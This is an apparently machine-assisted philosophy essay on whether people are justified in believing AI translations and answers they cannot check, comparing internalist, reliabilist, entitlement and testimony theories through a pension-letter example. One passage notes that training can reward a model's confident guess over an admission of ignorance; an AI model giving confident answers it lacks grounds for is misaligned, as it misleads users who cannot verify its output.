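# Justified Trust and Correct Answers: When Users Believe an AI They Cannot Check

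## What does it mean to trust an answer you cannot check?

People believe many things because they were told them, such as the date of a battle, the dose on a medicine label or the time of a meeting. A branch of epistemology, the study of knowledge, asks when such beliefs are justified. People now consult AI systems in the same way. Large language models, which generate text by predicting how it continues, answer questions, summarise documents and translate, and their users often cannot check whether the output is right. A user may therefore be reasonable in believing an answer from an unreliable system, and even a reliable system may give a false answer.

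Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan each have a letter from a pension office abroad, in a language they cannot read. Each pastes the letter into an AI translator and gets the same fluent English sentence, "Please return the enclosed form after 1 March."

Ana's model is reliable, meaning that it translates nearly all such letters correctly. Her translation is also right, because the office did write "after". Ben uses the same model, but the office wrote "before 1 March" in his letter and the model translated it as "after 1 March". Chloe's model looks just like Ben's but gets many letters wrong, and it made the same mistake with hers. Dan's model is as unreliable as Chloe's, but it happened to translate his letter correctly.

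| | The translation is true | The translation is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable model** | Ana | Ben |
| **Unreliable model** | Dan | Chloe |

The four translations on screen are worded identically. Suppose also that all four people have had the same experience with AI translation and have heard the same things about it. Then Chloe could give every reason for believing her translation that Ana could give for believing hers. The cases differ in the original letters, which all four are holding but cannot read, and in how each model performs on thousands of other letters, which none of them has seen. All four plan to post the form in March, which will be too late for Ben and Chloe.

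The example is artificially neat, but its parts are realistic. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) studies "critical meaning errors", mistranslations that invert the intent of a text, distort its facts or embed a social bias. It treats detecting them as a yes-or-no task in which the detector receives both the source sentence and the translation. Ben can't make that comparison, because he can read only one of the two texts.

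A translation can also reverse the meaning of a passage and still read well. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had AI models translate Buddhist scripture from Pali, a classical Indian language. In one verse, the daughters of Māra, the tempter, promise their father that they will catch the Buddha and bring him under Māra's power. In one translation, they instead tell their father that "you will be under our control". The English is clear, and a reader who had only this translation would wrongly believe that the daughters planned to control Māra.

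The same study includes a counterpart to the two models that look alike. Four leading models translated the same 1,700 passages in May 2026, and a panel of three other models judged the translations flagged for straying furthest from three published human versions. The panel found major errors in 4.0% of GPT-5.5's flagged passages and in 27.6% of Grok 4.3's. These shares cover only the flagged passages, so they are weak evidence of either model's overall error rate. Pali is also hard for models because they have few parallel texts to learn from. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that the models tested preserved negation almost perfectly in most languages. Ben's reversed deadline is similar to a lost "not", so a mistake like his should be rare in more widely used languages.

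Many people are in the same position as these four. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish site Realtid, and chatbots add to that total. Experts cited in the article warn that errors get harder to find as the text sounds more natural. The warning is plausible because readers may have little reason to suspect a fluent mistake. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which clumsy wording lowered readers' trust more than wrong meaning did, even though wrong meaning can mislead them more.

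### The terms

*A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes *trust* as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Ana and Chloe can trust their translators equally, although one translator deserves it more. An *unchecked answer* is one that the user believes without confirming it in any other way. An *undetectable error* is one that nothing available to this user at the time would reveal. Both the person and the time matter, because a neighbour who reads the language would spot Ben's error at a glance, and Ben will learn of it when the pension office writes again.

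In philosophy, *testimony* means telling someone something, in speech or writing, in or out of court. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a strict account by C. A. J. Coady, on which a speaker must, among other things, have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. Elizabeth Fricker does not restrict the subject matter or the speaker's relation to it. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires someone who intends to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably take an act of communication as conveying it.

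Whether a language model can testify depends on the account of testimony. If testimony requires an intention to inform, it is hard to see how a translation program could testify. Heersmink and colleagues class chatbots with "surrogate experts", tools that cannot testify but can direct people to what experts have said. Lackey's hearer testimony fits a program better, although a critic could still deny that a program performs acts of communication. In the broad sense, the sentence on Ben's screen is testimony because it is a written statement that he takes as telling him something. His case involves two pieces of testimony, the office's statement about the deadline and the model's translation of it, and only the translation is wrong.

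*Justification* makes a belief proper to hold, while *correctness* is the truth of the answer. A belief can have either without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* describes a detective who believes that Smith committed a murder because Smith's fingerprints are on the weapon and he had a strong motive. Those would be good reasons even if another person had committed the murder. Someone who picks Smith's name out of a hat may be right, but isn't justified in believing that Smith did it.

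*Knowledge* is more than true belief. A gambler who feels certain that red will come up does not know it will, even if it does. Philosophers have traditionally required justification as well, and most now think that even a justified true belief may not be knowledge if it is true only by luck.

*Subjective justification* means that a belief is reasonable given the evidence and experience one has. *Objective justification* means that the basis for a belief is in fact a good guide to the truth, whether or not one can tell. A traveller who reads the time off a stopped station clock, with no sign that anything is wrong, has subjective justification for believing it but lacks objective justification, because a stopped clock is a poor guide to the time. The usual measure of a good guide is *reliability*, the share of the beliefs produced by a source or method that are true. Because reliability is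 measured over many cases, a reliable source can still be wrong in a particular case, and an unreliable one can be right.

*Warrant* is whatever gives a belief good standing. One kind of warrant is an *entitlement*, a right to believe something whether or not one can cite reasons for it. The philosopher Fred Dretske compared it to the right to vote, which citizens have at eighteen without earning it or even knowing about it. The standard examples are beliefs from perception and memory, but Tyler Burge, another philosopher who developed the idea, extended it to "the word of others". Philosophers dispute what grounds such a right and whether a false belief can have it.

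Some philosophers distinguish having an *excuse* for a belief from being justified in it. A guest whose train breaks down is late but not to blame. Similarly, they hold, someone can reach a false belief through no fault of their own and still not be justified in holding it. Others, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that being blameless in a belief is the same as being justified in it.

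A *defeater* is information that removes a justification one would otherwise have. Ben would have one if his neighbour glanced at the letter and said that the form was due before March. He would have a different kind if he read that his translator often muddles dates, which would give him reason to doubt the source without showing that this answer is false. A defeater can itself be defeated, for example if Ben learned that the neighbour had been looking at last year's letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival theories of testimony that differ on whether a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, but on all of them an unanswered defeater removes the justification.

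A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Heersmink and colleagues give an example from 2023, when ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1815, almost three centuries after Leonardo's death. Only a reader who knows roughly when Leonardo lived would notice the mistake. They also quote a narrower use of the word from work on machine translation, where it means output "completely untethered from the source material". Ben's sentence is a hallucination only in the wider sense, because it follows his letter closely and gets one word wrong. This makes the error harder to catch than a wild invention would be.

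### Why an answer goes unchecked

Sometimes the user lacks the skill to check an answer. This is the most obvious obstacle for the four people with letters, who have the evidence in front of them but cannot read it. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. The visitors saw short Spanish messages with English translations, some of them faulty, rated each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. Visitors with high proficiency in Spanish noticed every type of error. The 63 who reported no Spanish noticed none, even clumsy phrases such as "a bristle instrument" (for a stringed one), which English speakers could detect from the English alone. The visitors had chosen to take part in a low-stakes game, so the result may not carry over to a letter about a pension.

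Xiao and colleagues also concluded that people without Spanish relied on the translations less because they were confident in them than because they didn't know what else to do. People can therefore rely on an answer without believing it. A tourist may follow a translated sign while unsure that it is right, ready to turn back. Ben, however, believes that his form is due after 1 March and has stopped thinking about it.

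When one person lacks the skill to check an answer, someone else can often check it for them. *AA v SOSHD* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's note on a British immigration appeal, describes a witness who wrote a letter in Arabic, had ChatGPT translate it into English, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge learned of this only after noticing that the letter ended with the chatbot's offer to adapt it into a formal affidavit. Nobody argued that the translation weakened the evidence, given that a person had played some part in it. Ben has nobody who can check for him, or has not thought to ask.

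In other cases the user could check, but checking would take too much time or money. A professional translator could settle the matter of the pension form for a fee and a few days' wait. A user can manage one such check, but not a check of every answer, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Coady makes a similar point, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that most people lack the time and resources to confirm for themselves what they hear about history, medicine or biology. At work, the obstacle is often a delay of minutes. Carpuat and colleagues cite a survey of 2,520 British public service professionals, a third of whom had used machine translation on the job, mostly in health and social care but also in the emergency services and the police. A nurse with a patient in pain may know of an interpreter but be unable to wait for one. Unlike users who lack the skill to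 check, users who lack time or money still have a choice, and whether skipping the check was reasonable depends partly on what was at stake.

For other answers, no independent source exists. Carpuat and colleagues note that people often use machine translation where a professional translator or interpreter is not realistically available. If the language is small and its speakers are far away, there may be nobody within reach who could say whether the output is right. An AI assistant might also summarise a phone call that nobody recorded. If the other party has since died, the user can check the summary only against their own memory.

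What counts as an independent check is not always obvious. Putting the same letter through the same model twice may only repeat the mistake. Translating the output back into the original language can give false reassurance. In one experiment that Carpuat and colleagues describe, people who had to write in a language they did not know became more confident in their text after back-translation, but its quality did not improve. A second model is more promising. Metzger and colleagues' panel found major errors in translations of 150 Pali passages, and for 132 of those passages it found one in only one model's translation. More than half of the other translations of those passages were never judged, because they were too close to the human versions to be flagged, so the true overlap may be larger. Still, if models tend to make errors in different places, a user with two of them has some chance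 of seeing them disagree. The user would then know that at least one translation was wrong, but would still be unable to read the letter.

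## Are you justified if the answer turns out to be wrong?

Ben and Chloe both falsely believe that their forms are due after 1 March. Ben's translator is good but made a rare mistake, while Chloe's makes many mistakes and looks no different. If Ben is justified, then a justified belief can be false. Chloe's case raises a separate problem, because if she is justified, then a belief from a bad source can be justified, provided that the believer has no way of telling how bad the source is.

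The usual argument about Ben starts from the claim that if justification guaranteed truth, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything about the world. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, trace the problem to Descartes, who imagined a demon that could give someone all their present experiences while making their beliefs about the world false. If such a demon is even possible, no experience guarantees that a belief about the world is true. Lehrer and Cohen therefore accept *fallibilism*, the view that a belief can be both justified and false. A fallibilist cannot fault Ben merely because his translation is wrong. Chloe's translation is wrong too, but she would have been relying on a bad translator even if it had got this letter right.

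### The same evidence

Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is in the believer's mind. Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, explains this using "non-factive" mental states, which a person can be in whatever the outside world is like. Examples are believing that the form is due after 1 March and seeming to remember that earlier translations were fine. Knowing the deadline is not a non-factive state, because nobody can know something false. Egeland (2018), in *The demon that makes us go mental*, uses "mentalism" for the claim that non-factive states determine all facts about justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stricter internalists add that believers must be able to find their reasons by reflection and offer them in defence.

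Ana, Ben and Chloe have had the same experience with AI translation and are looking at the same English sentence, so an internalist must judge them equally justified. But as Littlejohn points out, people can be equally justified without being justified. If all three had almost nothing to go on, an internalist could call them all unjustified, including Ana, who is right. If AI translations have served them well enough in the past to make belief reasonable, then all three are justified.

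Stewart Cohen defended this verdict in a 1984 paper, arguing that someone whose belief fits the available evidence is "not to be held responsible for circumstances beyond his ken". Chloe used her evidence as carefully as Ana did, and an adviser who knew only what Chloe knew could not have told her to believe anything else.

This view loosens the tie between justification and truth. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* quotes two internalists, John Pollock and Joseph Cruz, who accept this and conclude that "reliability has nothing to do with epistemic justification". But suppose Chloe goes on to translate a hundred letters with her model. She will be wrong about many of them, yet on this view she will be as justified as Ana every time, as long as nobody tells her about the errors. A critic can fairly ask what such justification is good for, if people want justified beliefs because they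 want true ones.

Lehrer and Cohen try to restore the connection between justification and truth through what a person accepts about reliability. On their theory, a belief is justified only if it is probable, given everything else the person accepts, that the person is reliable about such matters. Chloe accepts that her translator is good, which gives her what they call personal justification. They contrast this with "verific" justification, which must survive when every error is removed from what the person accepts. Without her mistaken view of the translator, Chloe has little to support her belief about the deadline. Ben's view of his translator is true, but he may still lack verific justification because he also assumed that this particular sentence was right, and verific justification cannot depend on any false assumption.

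### The same source

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by how the person formed it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, wanted to explain the standards people already use when they call beliefs justified. According to The Information Philosopher's *Alvin Goldman*, he gave guesswork and wishful thinking as examples of bad ways to form a belief, and thought they were bad because they often lead people wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* gives his two conditions for justification. The process that produced the belief must be reliable in the kind of environment where the person formed it, and the person must have no other reliable process available that, if also used, would have led them not to hold the belief.

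On this theory Ana and Ben are justified and Chloe is not. One mistake does not make Ben's translator unreliable. But Ben could lose his justification under the second part of the formula, because a neighbour who reads the language would have corrected him. If asking her is a process that Ben "has", he is not justified. Ana still is, since the neighbour would only have confirmed what she already believed. Ana and Ben would then differ in justification even though they used the same model in the same way.

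Whether a reliabilist should count Chloe as justified depends on how we describe the process behind her belief. "Believing this translator" is unreliable, but "believing AI translators" may well be reliable, provided that most of them are good. In that case, Ben and Chloe used the same reliable process and are both justified. We can also describe Ben's process so narrowly, as "believing this translator about this letter", that it fails every time. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It also arises for eyesight and memory, but it is worse for software, because a user may think of "the translator" as one thing while its accuracy changes with the version and the language. A reliabilist who wants to say that Chloe is unjustified has to explain why her process should be defined by the particular model she used, when nothing in her experience distinguishes it from the others.

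The best-known objection to reliabilism is that a belief can be justified even if the process that produced it is unreliable. Graham credits the objection to Cohen, who first published it with Lehrer, and illustrates it with two women, Norma and Vicki. Norma is walking round a park, and her eyes and ears give her true beliefs about it. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but a computer produces them while she floats in a vat of nutrients. Almost all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, and she cannot detect the deception.

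Vicki seems as justified as Norma. Like Norma, she takes her experience at face value and has no reason to suspect it. Yet the process behind her beliefs is almost completely unreliable. If Norma is justified, then so is Vicki, and reliability is not necessary for justification. This is the *new evil demon problem*. Descartes used his demon to ask whether anyone knows anything about the world. Cohen and Lehrer assume that Norma knows a good deal, and use the demon only to compare her with someone who does not.

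People judge Vicki to be justified because she responds to her experience just as she should, with no hint that anything is wrong. The same is true of Chloe, whose case is milder because only one of her sources is bad and somebody else could discover that. Chloe also chose her translator, unlike her eyes, which nobody chooses to have. These differences might make a reader less sure that she is justified, but they don't change how well she responds to her experience.

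Some reliabilists reject the intuition. Lyons (2012), in *Should Reliabilists Be Worried About Demon Worlds?*, argues that a demon's victims can have some justified beliefs, but that their perceptual beliefs do not seem justified on further reflection. Graham, using Ernest Sosa's word, calls this the "heroic" response and notes that its defenders usually grant that Vicki is rational. They can likewise say that Chloe is rational but her belief is unjustified.

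Other reliabilists try to keep the intuition by changing which worlds the process has to be reliable in. Goldman proposed in 1986 that it need only be reliable in "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He gave this up two years later, partly because of another of Cohen's examples, in which clairvoyance works as well for some imaginary creatures as sight does for us. They would surely be justified in trusting it, though it fails in any world we would call normal. Sosa proposed calling a belief "adroit-justified" if it comes from abilities that are reliable in our actual world. Vicki's beliefs meet this standard because she forms them by ordinary perception, which is reliable here.

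This last repair helps Chloe much less, because her translator is bad in the actual world. To count her as justified, a reliabilist would again have to describe her method broadly, as trusting translators or trusting what she reads. A reliabilist can therefore accept that Vicki is justified and still hold that Chloe is not.

### A right to believe

Fred Dretske agreed that people with the same experiences must have the same right to their beliefs, but he did not think that right always rests on reasons. In *Entitlement* (Dretske, 2000), he based it on compulsion: "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject." Someone looking at a bright screen believes there is a bright screen ahead before they can do anything about it. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so they can have no duty to withhold that belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske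 rejected reliability as the foundation for two reasons. Someone with good evidence of having swallowed a mind-altering drug should not believe in the three-foot bumblebee they seem to see, however well their eyes work. And a deceived twin like Vicki seems to have every right that Norma has.

Dretske held that people have a right only to beliefs that a responsible person in the same circumstances could not have avoided. The encyclopedia compares the careless believer to a drunk driver who hits a child. The driver may have been unable to stop at the moment of the accident, but a responsible person would have taken a taxi.

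Belief in a chatbot's answer does not look irresistible in this sense, although Ben cannot help seeing the words on his screen. *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, by Graham, describes the understanding of ordinary vocabulary as fast, nearly automatic and free of conscious inference. But Ben can understand that the sentence says "after 1 March" and still hold back from believing that the form is due after 1 March, like the tourist who follows a translated sign while unsure that it is right.

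Lehrer and Cohen offer a way to describe the gap, using a distinction Lehrer had drawn, following the philosophers Ronald de Sousa and Daniel Dennett, between belief, which often comes automatically, and acceptance, which is open to deliberation. They say that people can choose whether to accept what others tell them, and even what their own senses report, but that acceptance can become so habitual that it looks automatic. Someone who has used a translator every day for a year may accept its output as readily as she accepts what she sees. The comparison with the drunk driver then applies. If a responsible person would not have let the habit become so strong, she is not entitled to the belief just because the habit is strong.

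Ben's inability to simply decide to doubt the sentence is not enough to entitle him to believe it. Hardly anyone can drop a belief at will, even one reached by slow reasoning, so almost every belief would carry an entitlement if that were enough. On the narrower reading, Ana, Ben and Chloe are entitled in Dretske's way to believe that a certain sentence is on the screen, but not to believe its claim about the deadline. For that they must rely on reasons, and all three have the same ones.

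In *Dretske on epistemic entitlement* (2000), Michael Williams objected to the idea of rights without duties. Dretske allows that contrary evidence can defeat an entitlement. Williams infers that a fair challenge from another person can defeat it too, and that the believer can then recover it only by answering. So people need not justify every belief in advance, but they must be able to defend one when fairly challenged. Small children cannot do this, so they would lose many of the entitlements Dretske wanted to give them. If a friend asks Chloe why she trusts her translator, she can describe her good experiences with such tools, just as Ana can. But if a neighbour who has read the letter says "before March", she has no answer. The duty Williams describes would therefore reveal her mistake only if someone well informed happened to point it out.

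A different complaint is that being unable to resist a belief has no obvious connection with its being true. Tyler Burge's theory of entitlement connects warrant with truth by requiring reliability. *What Entitlement Is* (Majors, 2015) stresses that every warrant includes reliability, although a person with an entitlement need not be able to tell that it is there. The reliability is that of a *competence*, a capacity such as seeing or remembering, in normal conditions. For perception, these are roughly the conditions in which creatures acquired the capacity to perceive the things in question.

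Burge accepts that some false beliefs are warranted, because a competence that is reliable in normal conditions can still go wrong. Graham stresses that Burge means warranted, "not merely excusable or blameless". In *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's essays, Begby explains the related idea of a "brute error", which indicates neither fault nor malfunction in the person who makes it. If someone cleverly places a mirror in front of me, I will believe that an apple behind me is in front of me, even though my eyes are working perfectly. Ben's mistake is similar. His translator made an error, but he read the sentence correctly and believed it, as people normally believe what they read.

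But so did Chloe. Whether Burge's theory separates her from Ben depends on what the competence is. Burge holds that people also have a competence for taking in what others tell them, and a right to rely on it, though he had human speakers in mind. If Ben and Chloe are using this competence, they are using the same one, and Chloe's bad translator is an abnormal condition, which Burge thinks warrant can survive. For example, a walker who strays into a fine dust that bends the light, and so misjudges the shapes around her, is still warranted in believing her eyes. If instead the competence includes the translator, as a blind person's skill in getting about might include a cane, Chloe's competence is not reliable in any conditions and her belief has no warrant.

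Graham challenges Burge to explain why warrant should survive outside normal conditions. He points out that a Scottish banknote buys coffee in Glasgow, but this does not make it worth anything in a New Jersey café. Similarly, trusting what one reads is not obviously a good guide for Chloe here just because it works well in ordinary life. One could agree with Burge that warrant requires reliability in normal conditions and add that a person loses it outside them. Graham himself thinks that warrant persists, and he looks for the explanation in the functions that our capacities acquired over their history. If using a good translator counts as normal, his challenge does not affect Ben's case, because Ben's way of forming beliefs is reliable where he is.

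### Justified or only excused?

Some philosophers deny that either Ben or Chloe is justified. Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn hold that a belief is justified only if it amounts to knowledge. On this view, Ana is justified if she knows when her form is due. Ben and Chloe cannot know something false, so at most they have an excuse for believing it.

Littlejohn borrows a three-way classification from P. F. Strawson. People have a *justification* if they had sufficient reason for what they did. They have an *excuse* if they lacked sufficient reason but it would be wrong to criticise them, even though their powers of reasoning were in order. They have an *exemption* if they escape criticism because those powers were missing or impaired, as in infancy or insanity. Littlejohn allows that two people can believe something for the same reasons while only one of them has sufficient reason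 to believe it, so "sufficient reason" here means more than strong evidence.

Littlejohn uses this classification to try to answer the case of Vicki. People find her reasonable and blameless, but he argues that they would feel the same about someone with a good excuse. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants a gin and tonic and gets petrol in his glass. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath imagine the man protesting that he had every reason to think it was gin, and they take him to be justifying what he did. Littlejohn replies that the man would also have to be reasonable to have an excuse. If the glass had reeked of petrol, he would have had neither a justification nor an excuse. So the fact that Ben and Chloe were reasonable doesn't show whether they have a justification or an excuse.

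A common reply is that deceived people are more than merely blameless. Someone brainwashed into a belief is blameless, and Vicki is surely better off than that. James Pryor is a standard reference for the distinction between being blameless and being justified, which critics of reliabilism have used both for and against Vicki. Littlejohn, who lists Pryor among the philosophers who argue from this kind of contrast, answers that the brainwashed person has an exemption and Vicki has an excuse, so the difference between them is real but does not make her justified. I find this classification hard to fault, but it establishes only that Vicki's belief could be excused.

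Williamson instead bases the case for calling the belief excused on the norms that govern belief. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, reports that Williamson distinguishes three. The primary norm is to believe only what one knows. The secondary norm is to be the kind of person who generally follows the primary one, and the tertiary norm is to do what such a person would do in one's situation. Ben and Chloe meet the tertiary norm, since a careful person with their evidence would also have believed the translation, but they break the primary one. On Williamson's view, a belief that satisfies only the tertiary norm is excused rather than justified. He supports this with cases in which a belief seems to satisfy the tertiary norm but is intuitively unjustified. Dykstra argues that a more careful statement of the norm rules out these cases, so Williamson needs another reason to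 deny that following it justifies a belief. *On justifications and excuses* also concludes that the appeal to excuses fails to answer the demon problem, though it welcomes the attention to norms.

The excuse view is hardest to accept in Ben's case. Ana and Ben used the same good translator in the same way, yet on this view Ana is justified and Ben is not, because of a single word. The view also gives Ben's belief no better standing than Chloe's, even though her translator was bad. But Littlejohn has a fair point against reliabilists who find this absurd. If they say that Ben must be justified because he did all that anyone could expect, they have to say the same of Chloe, who did just as much. To separate the two, they must appeal to the quality of the translators rather than to Ben's good conduct.

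In *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988), Goldman had already tried to accommodate both sides. Mattey's lecture notes, *Reliabilism*, discuss Goldman's example of a person in a pre-scientific culture who makes a prediction by a method that everyone around him approves of, such as astrology. We are inclined to call his belief unjustified because the method is bad, but also to call it justified because he has no means of finding the flaw. Goldman concludes that we have two notions of justification. A *strongly* justified belief comes from a reliable method. A *weakly* justified belief comes from an unreliable one, but the believer does not think it unreliable, has no reliable way of telling that it is, and trusts no other process that would show that it is unreliable.

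Ana and Ben are then strongly justified, and Chloe is weakly justified if she had no way of finding out that her translator was bad. Goldman admits that "having a way" is vague. He also requires that people acquire their methods well, which may count against Ana, because she settled on her translator through the same experiences that led Chloe to a bad one. If such experiences usually lead people to good translators, Ana's choice was sound and Chloe was unlucky. If they don't, even Ana may lack strong justification. Goldman accepts that luck can affect who is justified, just as we hold a reckless truck driver who hits a child more accountable than an equally reckless one who doesn't.

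Laurence BonJour objected that this misses the intuition that the demon's victims are at least as justified as we are. On Goldman's definitions nobody can be both strongly and weakly justified, so Ana and Chloe have no kind of justification in common. One could fix this by defining weak justification as blamelessness alone. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then all have it, but so would a brainwashed person, and Robert Audi points out that a deceived person's beliefs have more in their favor than blamelessness.

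### Which disagreements are about words?

The table gives the verdicts on the assumption that the three users' shared evidence is good.

| Theory | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internalism** | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| **Process reliabilism** | Justified | Justified | Unjustified, though rational, if the process is trusting her own translator |
| **Dretske's entitlement** | Entitled only if the belief is irresistible | Same as Ana | Same as Ana |
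| **Burge's entitlement** | Warranted, if the right extends to machines | Same as Ana | Same as Ana if the competence is her own; unwarranted if it includes the translator |
| **Knowledge view** | Justified, if she knows | Excused | Excused |
| **Goldman (1988)** | Strongly justified | Strongly justified | Weakly justified |

Much of the disagreement in Chloe's column is verbal. An internalist calls her justified, Lehrer and Cohen call her personally justified, Goldman calls her weakly justified, a heroic reliabilist calls her rational, and Littlejohn calls her excused. All of them can agree that she reasoned well from what she had and that her translator was unreliable, so she has subjective justification but lacks objective justification. Graham notes that many internalists use "justified" and "rational" interchangeably. A reliabilist who grants that Chloe is rational already agrees with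 most of what those internalists say about her.

The dispute over Ben is harder to resolve, because changing the vocabulary would not remove it. He has subjective justification, and his translator is a good guide, so he has objective justification as well. Williamson and Littlejohn can accept both descriptions and still deny that he is justified, because they think a false belief breaks the rule that governs believing. A fallibilist thinks either that there is no such rule or that breaking it leaves the justification intact.

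Philosophers also disagree about which kind of justification turns a true belief into knowledge. If knowledge requires a reliable source, Chloe could not have gained it from her translator even on a day when the translator was right, as in Dan's case. She could have gained it if good evidence and some luck are enough.

AI answers also raise the question of whose reliability counts, which the older examples hardly raised. Vicki relies on her own senses, and the astrologer carries out his method himself. Chloe reads and reasons well, and the fault lies entirely in a program that somebody else built. She is in the same position as Ben if justification depends on how well she handles what she receives, but not if it depends on the whole route from the letter to her belief, because that route includes the program.

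## May you believe an AI answer without a reason to think it reliable?

The four people with letters from the pension office have all used AI translators before. Emil has a letter from the same office, but he has never used an AI translator or heard anything about them. He pastes the letter into one on a library computer and believes the English sentence it produces. He has no reason to doubt the sentence or to think it reliable.

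Philosophers have long disagreed about whether you may believe a human speaker you know nothing about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the two main positions as principles.

- *Positive Reasons*: a hearer's belief in what a speaker says is justified if and only if (a) the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these do not themselves rest in the end on testimony, and (b) the hearer has no undefeated defeater, that is, no unanswered indication that the testimony is false or unlikely to be true.
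- *Presumptive Right*: a hearer's belief in what a speaker says is justified if the hearer has no undefeated defeater of that kind.

*Reductionists* accept Positive Reasons. They think justification from testimony reduces to justification from perception, memory and inference, because hearers must use what they have seen and remembered to infer that the speaker is probably right. *Non-reductionists* accept Presumptive Right and treat testimony as a basic source of justification, like perception. If the principles apply to machines, reductionists must call Emil's belief unjustified and non-reductionists must call it justified.

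### The demand for reasons

Reductionism goes back to David Hume, and much of its appeal is that it guards against gullibility. If people needed no reason to think a source reliable, a reader could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger on a website picked at random, as long as they had no reason to doubt the post.

*Global* reductionists say a hearer needs reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. The hearer remembers that people have mostly been right, and infers that this speaker probably is too. Critics reply that nobody could collect such reasons without relying on testimony. A hearer who wants to confirm what Alice said may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable. The chain either leads back to Alice, which is circular, or never ends. Elizabeth Fricker objects that testimony is also too varied to have one useful level of reliability. Friends are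 reliable about what music they like but often not about politics. AI answers are just as varied, so a record of good translations is little evidence that a chatbot can supply the page number of a quotation.

*Local* reductionists, including Fricker, require reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. According to DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, Fricker thinks hearers get these reasons by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said what she did. A trustworthy speaker is sincere and competent on the subject. A friend who reports a flying saucer may be joking, deluded or right, and the hearer should believe her only if the best explanation is that she is both sincere and competent.

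It is unclear what sincerity would mean for a translation program, but a user can still ask whether the program is competent. Emil might explain the fluent sentence on his screen by supposing that the program translates well. He could explain it equally well by supposing that the program merely writes good English, and he cannot tell which explanation is true.

The demand for local reasons looks too strict in some cases where the speaker is human. Three-year-olds surely learn from their parents, though they have not lived long enough to check their parents' record. A visitor in a foreign city who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon replies that hearers can draw on the context even when they know little about the speaker. The visitor might reason that people usually know the streets they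 walk on and gain nothing by misdirecting tourists. Emil can't reason this way, because he doesn't know what translation programs tend to get right or how they go wrong.

Another objection draws on some psychological studies, which suggest that people are bad at telling when a speaker is lying or mistaken. If justification depended on monitoring speakers well, people would have much less of it than they suppose. Other researchers read the evidence as more favourable to people's ability to detect lies and mistakes.

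### The right to believe

Non-reductionists avoid these problems, but reductionists accuse them of permitting gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees a group of aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be in English, and the aliens seem to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no evidence for or against the report. Critics of non-reductionism say that believing it would be irrational, so having no reason to doubt it cannot be enough to justify belief.

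Emil is more like the finder than the hotel visitor, because the words are familiar to him but the source is not. Someone who picks up a human diary knows roughly what diaries are for and how often people write falsehoods in them. Nobody knows whether aliens keep diaries or write novels, or whether they use "tiger" as we do. A non-reductionist can reply that this ignorance is itself a defeater. But then the right to believe a source depends on knowing something about it, which is close to what reductionists said.

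Some philosophers combine the two positions. Fricker has suggested that adults need positive reasons and small children do not. Lackey holds that the hearer needs only enough reason to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker, but that the speaker must in fact be reliable. Critics say that such hybrids are open to the old objections or to new ones.

Lackey's view would give plausible verdicts if extended to machines. Emil fails on the hearer's side because he has no reasons at all. The other four may have enough reason from past experience, but Chloe and Dan fail on the speaker's side because their translators are bad. This fits the thought that Chloe did her part properly but still lacks something Ben has.

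### Which grounds could hold of a model?

Whether Emil could have a presumptive right depends on what justifies that right. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, based it on human nature. He thought God or nature had disposed people to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and had given them some sense of when not to trust a speaker.

Emil reads a sentence with the same readiness to believe and the same sense of when to be wary, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But he learned when to be wary from dealing with people. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that we do not know whether AI systems give the same signs of falsehood as people do, or whether users could notice different ones. Users may also start treating a program as a person without noticing, and so watch for the wrong signs.

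The disposition to tell the truth is harder to find in a model. Since people mostly write what they believe, a language model that continues their text tends to produce true statements on subjects that many people have written about correctly. Further training can strengthen this tendency, or weaken it by rewarding a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. A model may therefore have something that works like Reid's disposition, but one that comes from that model's own training. Reid could generalise about human beings because they share a nature, but the same reasoning does not extend to Ana's and Chloe's translators, which only look alike.

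A 2025 proposal by He and Yang, quoted by the philosopher Mizrahi, adapts Reid's view to machines. They hold that a belief based on an "artificial statement" is justified, unless something defeats it, if the system robustly shows artificial versions of two propensities, veracity and cautiousness. If Ana and Ben's translator has both, then Ana and Ben are justified, and so is Emil if he happened to sit down at a similar one. This gives users a right to believe only some machines, and Emil can't tell which.

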